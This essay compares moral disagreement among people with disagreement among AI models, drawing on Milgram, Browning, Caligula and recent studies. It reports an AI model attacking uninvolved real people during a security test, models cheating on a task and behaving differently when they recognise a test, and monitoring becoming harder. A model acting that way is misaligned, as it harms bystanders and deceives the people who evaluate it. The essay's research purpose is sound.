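Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes killings by Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of just under 500 men, most from Hamburg and many of them middle-aged workers. On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, they received orders to shoot about 1,500 Jews, mainly women, children and old people. Their commander, Major Trapp, wept and told the older men that anyone who did not feel up to it could step aside, and about a dozen did.

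Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the shooting got out of it. He adds that in decades of trials, defence lawyers never documented a case in which a German was severely punished for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. By late 1943 the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put 45,000 more on trains to Treblinka.

Browning attributes this mainly to conformity, deference to authority and unwillingness to leave the killing to comrades, against a background of war and propaganda. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion for *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and concluded that the men killed because they thought it right to kill Jews. If Browning is correct, the men had fairly ordinary values but failed to act on them under pressure, whereas if Goldhagen is correct, German culture had given them different values.

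Browning and Goldhagen both relied heavily on interrogations from the 1960s, when the men had strong reasons to hide any hatred they had felt. Many of the men were sick or got drunk after the massacre at Józefów, which fits Browning's account better. Some later volunteered for shootings and joked about them, which fits Goldhagen's, though killing may have changed them. The battalion probably included men who fit each account.

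The difference matters for the claim that people who disagree can still be trusted. Most of these men had grown up before the Nazis came to power. On Browning's account, a moral survey in Hamburg in 1930 would have found nothing unusual about them, and their neighbours could reasonably have trusted them in everyday matters. People may be trustworthy only in conditions where others have been able to observe them.

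### People who know the rules and don't care

A small minority of people seem to be dangerous even without unusual pressure. Psychopathy is a combination of traits that includes callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled surveys of the general population and put its prevalence at 4.5 percent, or 1.2 percent in studies that used the standard clinical checklist. The traits vary by degree, so the percentage depends heavily on the cutoff researchers choose. Most people counted as psychopathic never kill anyone.

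Psychopaths' moral verdicts can be surprisingly normal. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders and to other people (*Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, 2010), and the two groups answered in much the same way. Other researchers have found differences, though not always large ones. If Cima and colleagues are right, comparing verdicts can miss some of the most dangerous people in a population, because their answers fall well within the limits of human disagreement even though their conduct does not.

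### Outside the tested range

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suspects that human values have the same weaknesses as machine learning systems. An image classifier that recognises thousands of animals can label a panda a gibbon after someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. It can also fail on pictures unlike its training data. People's moral reactions likewise developed in a narrow range of conditions, and Dai sees no reason to expect them to work outside it. He had thought of human failures as something like software bugs that appear in rare cases, but he came to think it more likely that people behave sensibly in only a small range of possible situations.

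One of his examples is a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. Most people have no useful instincts about whether the player may switch the game off, whether it helps to save it first if she never intends to load it again, or whether it matters that identical creatures are living in another copy. Never switching it off could also be wrong, because that could waste computing power that would do more good elsewhere.

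An AI researcher replied that people can also reason explicitly, which should help them notice when a situation is too strange for their quick reactions. Another reader trusted instinct more than reasoning, arguing that a grand theory may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, but people instinctively object to killing so many. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but added that both can be wrong in the same direction. He gave Nazism and cults as examples of people exploiting such failures in others.

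Dai has no way to measure the range of conditions in which people behave safely, and it may be wider than he fears. Humans evolved in small bands, yet very few of those who now live in cities of ten million attack the strangers they pass. They had thousands of years to adjust, though, and Dai is worried about technology that changes people's circumstances much faster. He hasn't shown that people are dangerous outside the conditions they are used to, but their safety there is unproven too. In Milgram's experiments, an experimenter's instructions were enough to get many participants to give what they believed were severe electric shocks within an hour.

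### The ideally coherent Caligula

Careful thought may not keep everyone from moral extremes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula" who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has all the facts, including what pain feels like, and none of his aims conflict, so a critic can call him evil but can't find a mistake in his reasoning.

Sharon Street discusses this Caligula in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She holds that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, so she accepts that he would have reason to torture people. She also stresses how different he would have to be from any real human. If Gibbard and Street are right, consistency alone doesn't keep anyone's values within limits. Human limits would have to come from people's shared nature and their upbringing, and a flawless reasoner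 with neither could end up valuing anything.

Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks reason can do more. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that anyone who values anything must value her own humanity, because it is what makes her ends worth pursuing, and that consistency then requires her to value humanity in others. The last step is doubtful because Caligula could apparently value his own power to choose and care nothing for anyone else's.

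Derek Parfit predicted in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would come to have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. That may be true, but it is true by definition if anyone who still disagrees is assumed to be under a distorting influence.

People who expect reflection to bring humans together need only claim that beings who start with similar emotions would end up with similar values, which doesn't have to include Caligula. Yudkowsky's genetic argument gives this claim some support. They can also point out that every country has now outlawed slavery and that hardly anyone who considers the question wants it back. However, countries did not reach this verdict independently. The British navy suppressed the Atlantic slave trade by force, and American abolition took a civil war. Careful thought also did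 not lead Aristotle to reject slavery.

Professional philosophers offer another test of how reflection affects moral disagreement. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, they divided roughly into thirds between the main families of ethical theory, so reflection has not removed their disagreement. Yet hardly any of them would defend slavery or torture for fun. Reflection may therefore do more to rule out extreme views than to bring people to agreement, which is what the optimist would want. But these philosophers also grew up in societies that had already abolished slavery, so we can't tell how much of their rejection of extreme views came from reflection.

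### Psychology, culture and lack of power

Shared psychology seems to explain much of people's reluctance to hurt someone at close quarters. In Milgram's experiments, full obedience fell from 65 percent when the victim was in another room to 30 percent when the volunteer had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate. After the massacre at Józefów, the superiors of Reserve Police Battalion 101 left most of the shooting in the next operations to auxiliary troops. The policemen mostly rounded people up for the trains, which they found easier than shooting. This restraint is therefore weakest when the harm is indirect or far away, and a small minority of people have little of it.

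Culture sets other limits. Danes today do not think they may own people, although they have the same kind of brain as the Danes who used slaves on Caribbean sugar plantations until 1848. Cultural limits can exclude things that human nature permits. They can also disappear much faster than a shared emotion could. The men of Battalion 101 had lived under Nazi rule for less than ten years when they began shooting Jewish civilians.

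Some apparent limits on people's values are only limits on their power. It is hard to distinguish a man who would enslave his neighbours if he could from one who never would, especially where courts and police give both the same reasons to behave. But lack of power can't fully explain human restraint. When Milgram let volunteers choose the shock level, nearly all of them kept it low, though they believed they could seriously hurt another man. Still, a few exceptions are enough to widen the range of human values, and people with no scruples have usually lacked the means to do much damage.

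The real Caligula became emperor of Rome at 24, which gave him the power to torture and kill people for amusement. Ancient historians say he did, though they hated him. Officers of his own guard murdered him less than four years into his reign. Like every tyrant since, he had to rely on other people to protect him, and he couldn't control what they wanted.

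## How can disagreement among people and among AI models be compared fairly?

A fair comparison would give the same moral cases to a group of people and a group of models, then measure how often members of each group disagree with one another and how extreme their verdicts get. Choosing groups that match and finding cases that are equally new to both are harder than the arithmetic.

### Which models match a culture?

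The optimistic reply is about people who grew up in one culture. The closest AI equivalent is a set of models from one developer that share the same training text, model specification and reward training but have different random starts. These models differ only by chance, so any disagreement between them is about something their training did not settle.

Chance alone makes models differ. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on models that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The models were about equally accurate overall but disagreed on individual items and generalised differently to unfamiliar data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an experiment in which copies of a small Llama model received the same extra training with different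 seeds. In the most extreme case, the model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

Comparing people from one town with models trained on the same texts in different orders favours the models, because the people have different parents, genes and friends. If the models still disagree as much as the people do, their training has settled their values less firmly than an upbringing does. If they disagree less, part of the reason is that their training was nearly identical.

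Few researchers can train a group of leading models to compare, since training even one is very expensive. Smaller sets exist, but according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the studies that compared many training runs on the same text included no model trained to refuse requests.

Successive versions of a model from one company are easier to get. But the company changes how it trains each version, often to correct the previous one, so disagreement between versions reflects both chance and the company's intended changes. This comparison is useful mainly to someone who trusted last year's model and is deciding whether to trust this year's.

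Models from rival companies have different specifications, so some of their disagreement reflects what each company wanted. However, they are the models that people use. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five of them. A suitable human group to compare them with would be people from several countries who read much of the same news.

To test the optimistic reply, researchers should compare models trained in the same way with people from one culture, and separately compare rival companies' models with a more mixed group of people. Mismatched groups can skew the result in either direction. Rival companies' models would look very divided compared with a few siblings, while models trained in the same way would look very united compared with people from around the world.

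### Asking one model two hundred times

Asking one model the same question many times can't replace asking different respondents, though it would be much easier, because all the model's answers come from one set of values.

*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) compared 108 people with one Llama model. Both rated how able a person seemed from sentences about everyday tasks, some containing "even" and others "only". The model rated each sentence 20 times on each of four versions of the scale, at a randomness setting that many researchers assume produces human-like variety. All 2,400 of its ratings for the "only" sentences were 5 out of 5, while people averaged 4.31. In a follow-up test, raising the randomness setting further barely changed the model's answers. Brousse and Radpour regard the variation that did occur in its answers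 as noise around one fixed judgement, whereas people differ because they interpret the sentences differently.

A model can describe human disagreement without reproducing it in its own answers. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model picked the same option in all 200 calls when asked to sample one outcome at a time. When asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 percent for one option and 30 percent for the other.

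When a model is told to play different people, its answers usually still vary less than real people's. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares simulated respondents with real answers to the World Values Survey. On average, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only 23 or 24 percent of that of the real answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 outcomes.

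Repeated answers are still worth collecting, because some models give different answers to the same question. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites an experiment in which random sampling flipped a model's safety decision on about a quarter of prompts. A model that gives a terrible answer once in a thousand tries will give it often if millions of people ask. So researchers could measure spread using each model's most common answer, and outer limits using the share of all its answers that are extreme. They should not compare each model's worst answer out of 20 with a person's only answer.

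### Agreement and chance

Suppose a share *p* of a group picks one of two options. Two random members both pick that option with probability *p*² and both pick the other with probability (1 − *p*)², so they agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Researchers can measure agreement within a group by squaring the share that chose each option and adding up the squares. With two options, the result is 50 percent when the group splits evenly and 100 percent when it is unanimous. The same calculation works for more than two options. Researchers need to do this for each case separately and then average the results.

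The formula allows a member to be paired with itself, which hardly matters among a thousand people but inflates agreement a lot among five models. If three models choose one option and two choose the other, *p* is 0.6 and the formula gives 52 percent agreement. But five models form ten pairs, and only four of them, or 40 percent, agree. With so few models, researchers should count the actual pairs.

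Some agreement also happens by chance. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three people each judge 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher who has seen a colleague and close friend bullying students must decide whether to report it. Two of the three pairs of annotators agreed on 65 percent of the dilemmas, which is only 15 percentage points above the 50 percent expected if they had answered by tossing coins.

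Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person picks each option across all the cases. If two people each pick option 1 half the time, their chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. For the two pairs of annotators, kappa was therefore (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.30, which means their agreement exceeded chance by 30 percent of the maximum possible amount.

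The same annotators agreed much more about which option was better for the person in the dilemma, with kappas between 0.88 and 0.96, than about what to do. When they read the consequences of each option before deciding, their agreement on what to do rose only slightly, to between 66 and 69 percent, so missing information explains little of their disagreement.

Kappa can mislead on familiar cases. Suppose 95 percent of the acts in a survey are obvious wrongs, and two people each condemn 95 percent of all the acts. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent. If they agree on 92 percent, kappa is only about 0.16, even though they disagree on just 8 percent of the acts. Researchers can avoid this by including about as many acceptable acts as wrong ones, and by reporting raw agreement alongside kappa.

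Both figures also depend heavily on the cases. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that human annotators agreed on 88 percent of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.755, on items that the researchers had chosen partly for clarity. The gap between 65 and 88 percent probably comes more from the items than from the annotators. A human score from one set of cases therefore can't serve as a standard for models that judged another set.

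### Verdicts that almost nobody gives

Agreement statistics measure how spread out verdicts are, so testing whether models stay within the range of human verdicts requires a different statistic. No survey can find the rarest human verdicts, so a practical substitute for the exact limits of that range is to call a verdict "rare" if fewer than 1 percent of people give it, and then calculate what share of the models' verdicts are rare.

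The share of an AI model's verdicts that are rare among people means little until researchers compare it with the same share for people, who also give rare verdicts. The people compared must be a held-out group, whose answers the researchers did not use to decide which verdicts were rare. Otherwise people would have an unfair advantage. For example, if a verdict is rare when less than 1 percent of a reference group gives it, no member of a group of 100 could give a rare verdict, because each member is 1 percent of the group.

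In an invented example, people agree with each other 92 percent of the time on familiar cases, and models agree with each other 97 percent of the time. On novel cases, the rates are 62 percent for people and 70 percent for models. For simplicity, suppose each group splits on every novel case as it does on the case of a widower who wants a chatbot of his late wife.

| Verdict | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
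| Build the chatbot | 76 | 83 |
| Decline | 20 | 9 |
| Build it only if the wife's family agrees | 3.5 | 2 |
| Build it and have it secretly discourage him from meeting anyone new | 0.5 | 6 |

The models pass on spread, because they disagree less than people do on both kinds of case. But they fail on limits, because 6 percent of their verdicts on novel cases fall outside the human range, compared with 0.5 percent for a held-out group of people. The agreement figure barely reflects this failure, since it would have risen only from 70 to 71 percent if every model that chose the secret manipulation had declined instead.

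If a hundred models choose the sinister option in 6 percent of cases overall, six of them may choose it every time, or all hundred may each choose it 6 percent of the time. A developer could withdraw the six models in the first situation, but would have to retrain all hundred in the second. Researchers should therefore report the rate for each model as well as the overall rate.

A rare verdict isn't necessarily dangerous. A model that agreed to build the chatbot but insisted that it speak only in verse would also fall outside the human range. Raters could grade rare verdicts for harm without knowing whether each came from a person or a model. They should grade common verdicts too, because those can also be harmful. A survey of Roman citizens, for example, would probably have found wide acceptance of slavery and almost no support for abolishing it.

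### How many people and how many models?

If a share *r* of people hold a view, a random sample of *n* people includes none of them with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. Researchers need to sample 299 people to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one who holds a view that 1 percent of people hold, and 2,995 people if one in a thousand hold it.

Researchers need to survey more people to tell whether a verdict is above or below the 1 percent line. Among 300 people, a verdict that 2 percent hold would turn up about six times and one that 0.5 percent hold once or twice, so chance could easily hide the difference. Among 1,000 people, the expected counts are 20 and 5, which researchers would rarely confuse. Researchers should also question anyone who gives a rare verdict a second time, since careless clicking can produce one.

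Many studies that compare people with models are far too small to show the outer limits of human disagreement. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five people judge each of their 307 dilemmas. A group of five has about a 5 percent chance of including anyone with a view that 1 percent of people hold. That is not a flaw in a study of typical choices. Larger samples are feasible, since Awad and colleagues reached 70,000 people through a website.

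Getting enough models is the harder part. Suppose 15 models from one recipe all give acceptable verdicts on a case. Even if 18 percent of the models the recipe could produce would give a bad verdict, a sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Asking the same 15 models more questions would reveal little about other models from the recipe.

Shared training data makes this worse when the models come from different companies. The companies train on much of the same public text, so their models can agree because they share a source, just as many people can repeat one newspaper's mistake. A standard formula for the effective size of a sample is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between members. With 15 models and a correlation of 0.5, the effective size is 15/8, so the 15 models estimate an average about as precisely as two independent ones would.

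People from one culture share influences too, so researchers should not try to remove all the correlation between models. Agreement between models accurately describes the models that exist, but agreement among 15 models should not be counted as 15 separate confirmations that a verdict is right, or that training on human text reliably produces good values.

### New to whom?

Training data often includes the dilemmas researchers use to test models, such as the trolley problem, so the models' answers may show little about how they extrapolate to new cases. Researchers call this leakage and rarely check for it. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which controlled for it. Machidon and colleagues took their items from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios that has been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some items along with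 the expected answers.

Writing new dilemmas helps, but a model may already have been trained on similar ones. It may have read hundreds of articles about chatbots like the widower's, and its developer may even have trained it on a case in which an AI agent discovers that it could copy itself to another computer. If researchers call both cases novel because people find them strange, they will be comparing people's judgments about unfamiliar cases with models' responses to familiar ones, and will probably overestimate how much models agree on new cases.

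Familiarity seems to matter in model training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained from different seeds came to make similar predictions faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones. Predicting words is very different from judging dilemmas, but the result is a reason to classify each case both by how familiar it is to people and by how often similar cases appear in the training text. Only cases that are new to both people and models allow a fair test of extrapolation. Outsiders can't properly identify these cases when a model's training data is secret.

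### Options, reasons and actions

Limiting people to two options can hide what they would really do. When Choi and colleagues added two more options to each of their dilemmas, a compromise and one that changed the terms of the conflict, people abandoned both original options about 60 percent of the time. Much of the disagreement in a two-option survey may therefore be between people who would have preferred the same compromise.

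Who writes the extra options may also matter. People chose the extra options written by humans 60 percent of the time, and the 15 models chose them 41 percent of the time. When OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the extra options, people chose them 62 percent of the time and the models 82 percent. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole increase among the models. Still, if a model writes all the options, models could appear to favor compromise much more than people do. Researchers could avoid this problem by letting both groups answer freely and sorting the answers afterwards, which would also allow for extreme verdicts the researchers hadn't thought of.

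Refusals should be counted the same way for people and AI models. One of the 14 models that Shafiei and colleagues tested gave no usable answer to 91 percent of one set of questions, and they left that model out of their main results. Excluding it made sense for their purpose, but a comparison with people should count "I won't answer" as a verdict, just as a poll should count "not sure."

Two people can give the same verdict for different reasons, as Harriet and Colin did on every familiar case. Machidon and colleagues therefore asked people and models which moral principles supported their verdicts. They measured the overlap between two respondents by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one of them chose. On everyday cases, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. Such differences may help predict disagreement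 on new cases, though the reasons people or models state need not be the ones that led to their verdicts.

What a model says can also differ from what it does. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the test in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

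Like models, people don't always do what they say is right, as Milgram's volunteers showed. A fair comparison therefore matches statements with statements and actions with actions. Asking people what is right but observing how models act would make the models look worse than they are, and the reverse would make them look better.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and they may then behave differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's published results from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, internal signs linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour,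 or in which direction.

Telling a model that a task is part of a benchmark can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment with a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, cheated in 34 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

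However, recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its results in opposite directions. This fits peralice's experiment, because the added line also mentioned what the benchmark measured.

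If the models all guess what a moral test is for and give the answer they think the testers want, their answers will look less varied and less extreme than they should. People do something similar when they give a pollster a respectable answer, which is why Cohn and colleagues tested people with lost wallets instead of a questionnaire. Recognizing the test makes the comparison unfair to the extent that it changes one group's answers more than the other's.

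Researchers can estimate how much a model's decisions depend on whether a case looks like a test by varying the cues while keeping the case the same. Shafiei and colleagues did this for fairness. One version of each dilemma stated the race and gender of the people involved, as a typical fairness test would. In the other, the model had to work these out from a logic puzzle. With the labels hidden, decisions against the person in the dilemma became 4.4 percentage points more common on average, while decisions in that person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models nearly always solved the puzzles and so identified the people correctly. For the smaller models, though, the effort of solving the puzzle explained most of the change. Researchers could vary the cues in the same way for people and compare the change in their decisions with the change in the models'.

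They can also look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This may not work for much longer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

### Power that testers can't take back

A test can include the particular tasks at which some models already outdo every person, but it can't include power that the testers can't take back, because a model with that power would no longer be in a test. The testers can only tell the model that it controls a country's power stations, or build it a simulation. A model that could run the real power stations might well notice that these were fake, and its behaviour would then show only how it treats a simulation. A model may also mistake a real situation for a simulation. In the tests by Järviniemi and colleagues,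 Mythos 5 often decided on poor grounds that the people it was attacking were simulated.

Testers also have to imagine a situation before they can build it. An AI with abilities no person has had may see options that no tester would think of, and human raters might not understand those options well enough to judge how harmful they are.

There would also be no human group to compare it with. Nobody has ever run as a million copies, so researchers could only ask people what they think they would do. Such predictions can be badly wrong even for far less strange situations, as they were when psychiatrists predicted the result of Milgram's experiment.

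Researchers could still increase a model's apparent power in steps, from managing one person's calendar to running a company's payroll and then a simulated power grid, and measure the share of its verdicts that are both rare and harmful at each step. An increase would be a clear warning, but a flat share would be less informative because good behaviour within the tested range might not continue beyond it, as with the Zebon predictions.

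## Do AI models disagree more than people do?

Nobody has yet compared similarly trained models with people from one culture on cases that are new to both. Existing studies cover parts of this comparison, and their results seem to conflict because they compare different groups. A single model's verdicts vary much less than those of a crowd of people. Leading models from rival companies agree on clear cases about as often as people do, and split on some contested ones. The optimistic reply depends most on how far models with the same training differ in their moral verdicts on new cases, and there is almost no evidence on that.

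### Twelve models and 300,000 hard requests

In the largest study, AI models appear to disagree enormously. Zhang and colleagues tested five models from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. They took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had AI models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral lesson. For each request, a Claude model wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and placed every model's answer on it.

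At least two of the twelve models differed clearly on over 220,000 of more than 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged strongly on over 70,000. But twelve models form 66 pairs, and one differing pair was enough to count a request among the 220,000. A group of twelve people would often include such a pair too. If 90 percent of a population favour one answer and 10 percent favour another, a random group of twelve contains both views with probability 1 − 0.9¹² − 0.1¹², or about 72 percent, which is close to the models' rate of about 73 percent (220,000 out of 300,000).

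The 70,000 strong divergences are harder to explain away, but Zhang and colleagues didn't put the requests to people, so there is no human disagreement to compare them with. They also deliberately made the requests hard by forcing a choice between two values and rewriting each request so that the user was already pushing for one of them.

OpenAI trains its models on one published specification, yet Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 requests, after removing near-duplicates, that strongly divided the five OpenAI models they tested. All five broke the specification on 9.7 percent of the requests where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they disagreed least. This is probably because the specification contradicts itself on such requests, for instance by requiring models both to assume good intentions and to withhold risky information. The five models also differ in size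 and age, which could explain some of the disagreement.

The models were more alike on some serious matters. All of them refused more often when a request carried a risk of child grooming. When a user asked for a viral meme that would attract teenagers to vaping, the models differed mainly in how they avoided helping. Some refused, and others wrote a meme about quitting. An optimist would hope for this pattern, in which models are all cautious when the stakes are high and vary elsewhere.

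Zhang and colleagues also looked for outliers, answers at least four points away from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. Grok 4 tended to go along with requests that other models resisted, and told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to refuse requests that other models treated as harmless, and was one of three Claude models that would not write a grieving user a letter in the voice of their late father.

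People do all of these things. They tell each other how to vote, and many would feel uneasy about impersonating somebody's dead father. The published outliers therefore vary widely, but none falls outside the range of human disagreement. The study was unlikely to find a verdict outside that range, because the models that wrote the requests refused to write many of the most dangerous ones.

### Do models agree on everyday cases?

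Early evidence suggested that models disagree even about ordinary life, although they learned from much the same text. In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) gave seven models 10,826 posts from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. They chose posts that, as far as they could tell, were too recent to be in the models' training data. The models could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

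In one post, someone refuses to buy emergency contraception for their 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety, and tells her to go into the shop herself. The seven models gave four different verdicts. On most posts, between three and five of the seven agreed. Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, both from OpenAI, scored only 0.31 with each other, and some pairs scored below zero.

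Chance variation can't explain the disagreement between GPT-4 and Claude Haiku. When asked again, each mostly repeated its earlier answers, with alphas of 0.85 and 0.89 respectively, so each judged the cases fairly consistently but differently from the other.

The most extreme results probably reflect incompetence more than values. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79 percent of cases and only the other party in 1 percent, while Reddit users blamed only the other party in 76 percent. Mistral 7B answered about three quarters of the time that either everybody or nobody was at fault. These were small models from 2023, and verdicts this lopsided may mean that they didn't understand the options. The seven models matched Reddit users better as a group than their disagreements with each other suggest. When more of them blamed or cleared the poster, a larger share of Reddit users had done the same. Their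 individual quirks seem to have partly cancelled out, as independent judges' mistakes do.

Newer models agree much more, at least on easier tests. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tested five models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 scenarios. All five gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 79 of them. Agreement on the other 21 was close to chance, with an alpha of 0.08.

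That low figure exaggerates how much the models disagree, because it covers only the 21 scenarios on which they weren't unanimous. Over all 100 scenarios, two models picked at random agreed about 90 percent of the time. Five models form ten pairs, of which six agree when there is one dissenter and four agree when the models split three to two. An average of 5.4 therefore means that about 15 of the 21 scenarios had a single dissenter and about six had a three-to-two split. When the models reasoned before answering, the average on the disputed scenarios rose to 6.7 pairs, but the study made enough comparisons that this could be chance.

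The scenarios were not very new, since they included 15 trolley problems and similar dilemmas, and half of the 100 were variants of 20 basic situations. No people answered them either. Machidon and colleagues tested both people and models on 500 short and fairly clear cases. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, agreed with one another on 91 percent of verdicts, and the human annotators agreed on 88 percent. Each model matched the human majority on 88 or 89 percent of the cases.

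This is the most direct comparison available, and the models agreed slightly more than the people did. With only three models and a pool of five people, the three-point gap means little. The models may also have seen some of the cases in training. Still, the result fits the claim that leading models now agree on familiar cases about as much as people do.

This doesn't prove that models have converged since Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, because the tasks were different. The models in that study chose from five verdicts, and most of the forum's posts are less clear-cut.

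### Who gets the kidney?

We can learn more about extrapolation from contested cases, and some of the best human data on them is about kidney allocation. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave models the choices that people had faced in three earlier experiments. In each choice, two patients need a kidney and only one kidney is available. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1, were mostly from 2024 and early 2025.

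When every consideration favored the same patient, more than 90 percent of people usually chose that patient, and the models did too. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient that most people did not. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to obesity and time spent waiting.

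The models also disagreed with each other. In one experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Given a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer and a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks, DeepSeek would pick the 30-year-old and Gemini 2.0 Flash the 70-year-old. These models resemble Harriet and Colin, who each judge by one consideration and ignore the other.

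People mostly put age first too, but they could favor the older patient when the younger one both drank heavily and had been ill. A strict priority is more worrying than an unusual balance of weights, because no combination of lower-ranked attributes can outweigh it. But the experiment used only two levels of each attribute, so it can't show whether the models would have kept to their priorities in a more extreme case.

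Each of eight models was far more consistent than the human population. In a set of 14 choices, 17.3 percent of people's answers went against the majority. Each model answered the whole set 60 times, and the share of minority answers ranged from 0.2 to 6.2 percent. These are presumably departures from each model's own usual choice. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest share, preferred patients with fewer dependants when nothing else differed, unlike most people. If its answers had been compared with the human majority's, even one such choice in 14 would have put its share above 7 percent.

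The models also rarely expressed indecision. When Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip as a way to choose between the patients, people used it in many kinds of cases, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the most coins of any model, though far fewer than people. Replacing the coin flip with "I need more information" or a statement that both patients deserved the kidney made little difference.

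Newer models also seem to be more decisive than people. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how much of a respondent's judgement was close to an even split between two options. People scored 0.6, while the Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored 0.2 or less. Two other models came close to the human figure, but according to the paper this was due to randomness, and the models probably did not recognise the choices as hard.

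Decisiveness affects how often people or models contradict each other. Many Americans are unsure about embryo editing, so two of them seldom contradict each other outright. Models that always choose a side will contradict each other whenever they lean different ways, even slightly. Decisiveness also matters for safety, because an AI that doesn't recognize that a choice is hard has no reason to stop and ask a person.

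Training can make models flip a coin instead of choosing, but so far they mostly do so in different cases from people. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and then tested them on those people's other decisions. When the coin was not an option, training raised the best model's accuracy from 58 to 77 percent. Models trained with the coin as an option began to flip it quite often, but more than 60 percent of their flips were on decisions where the person had made a choice.

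Choi and colleagues found that on dilemmas with a compromise added to the two original options, models matched people much better when people chose the compromise than when they chose one of the original options. Many real dilemmas allow a compromise, though deciding who gets a single kidney does not.

### One model against a crowd

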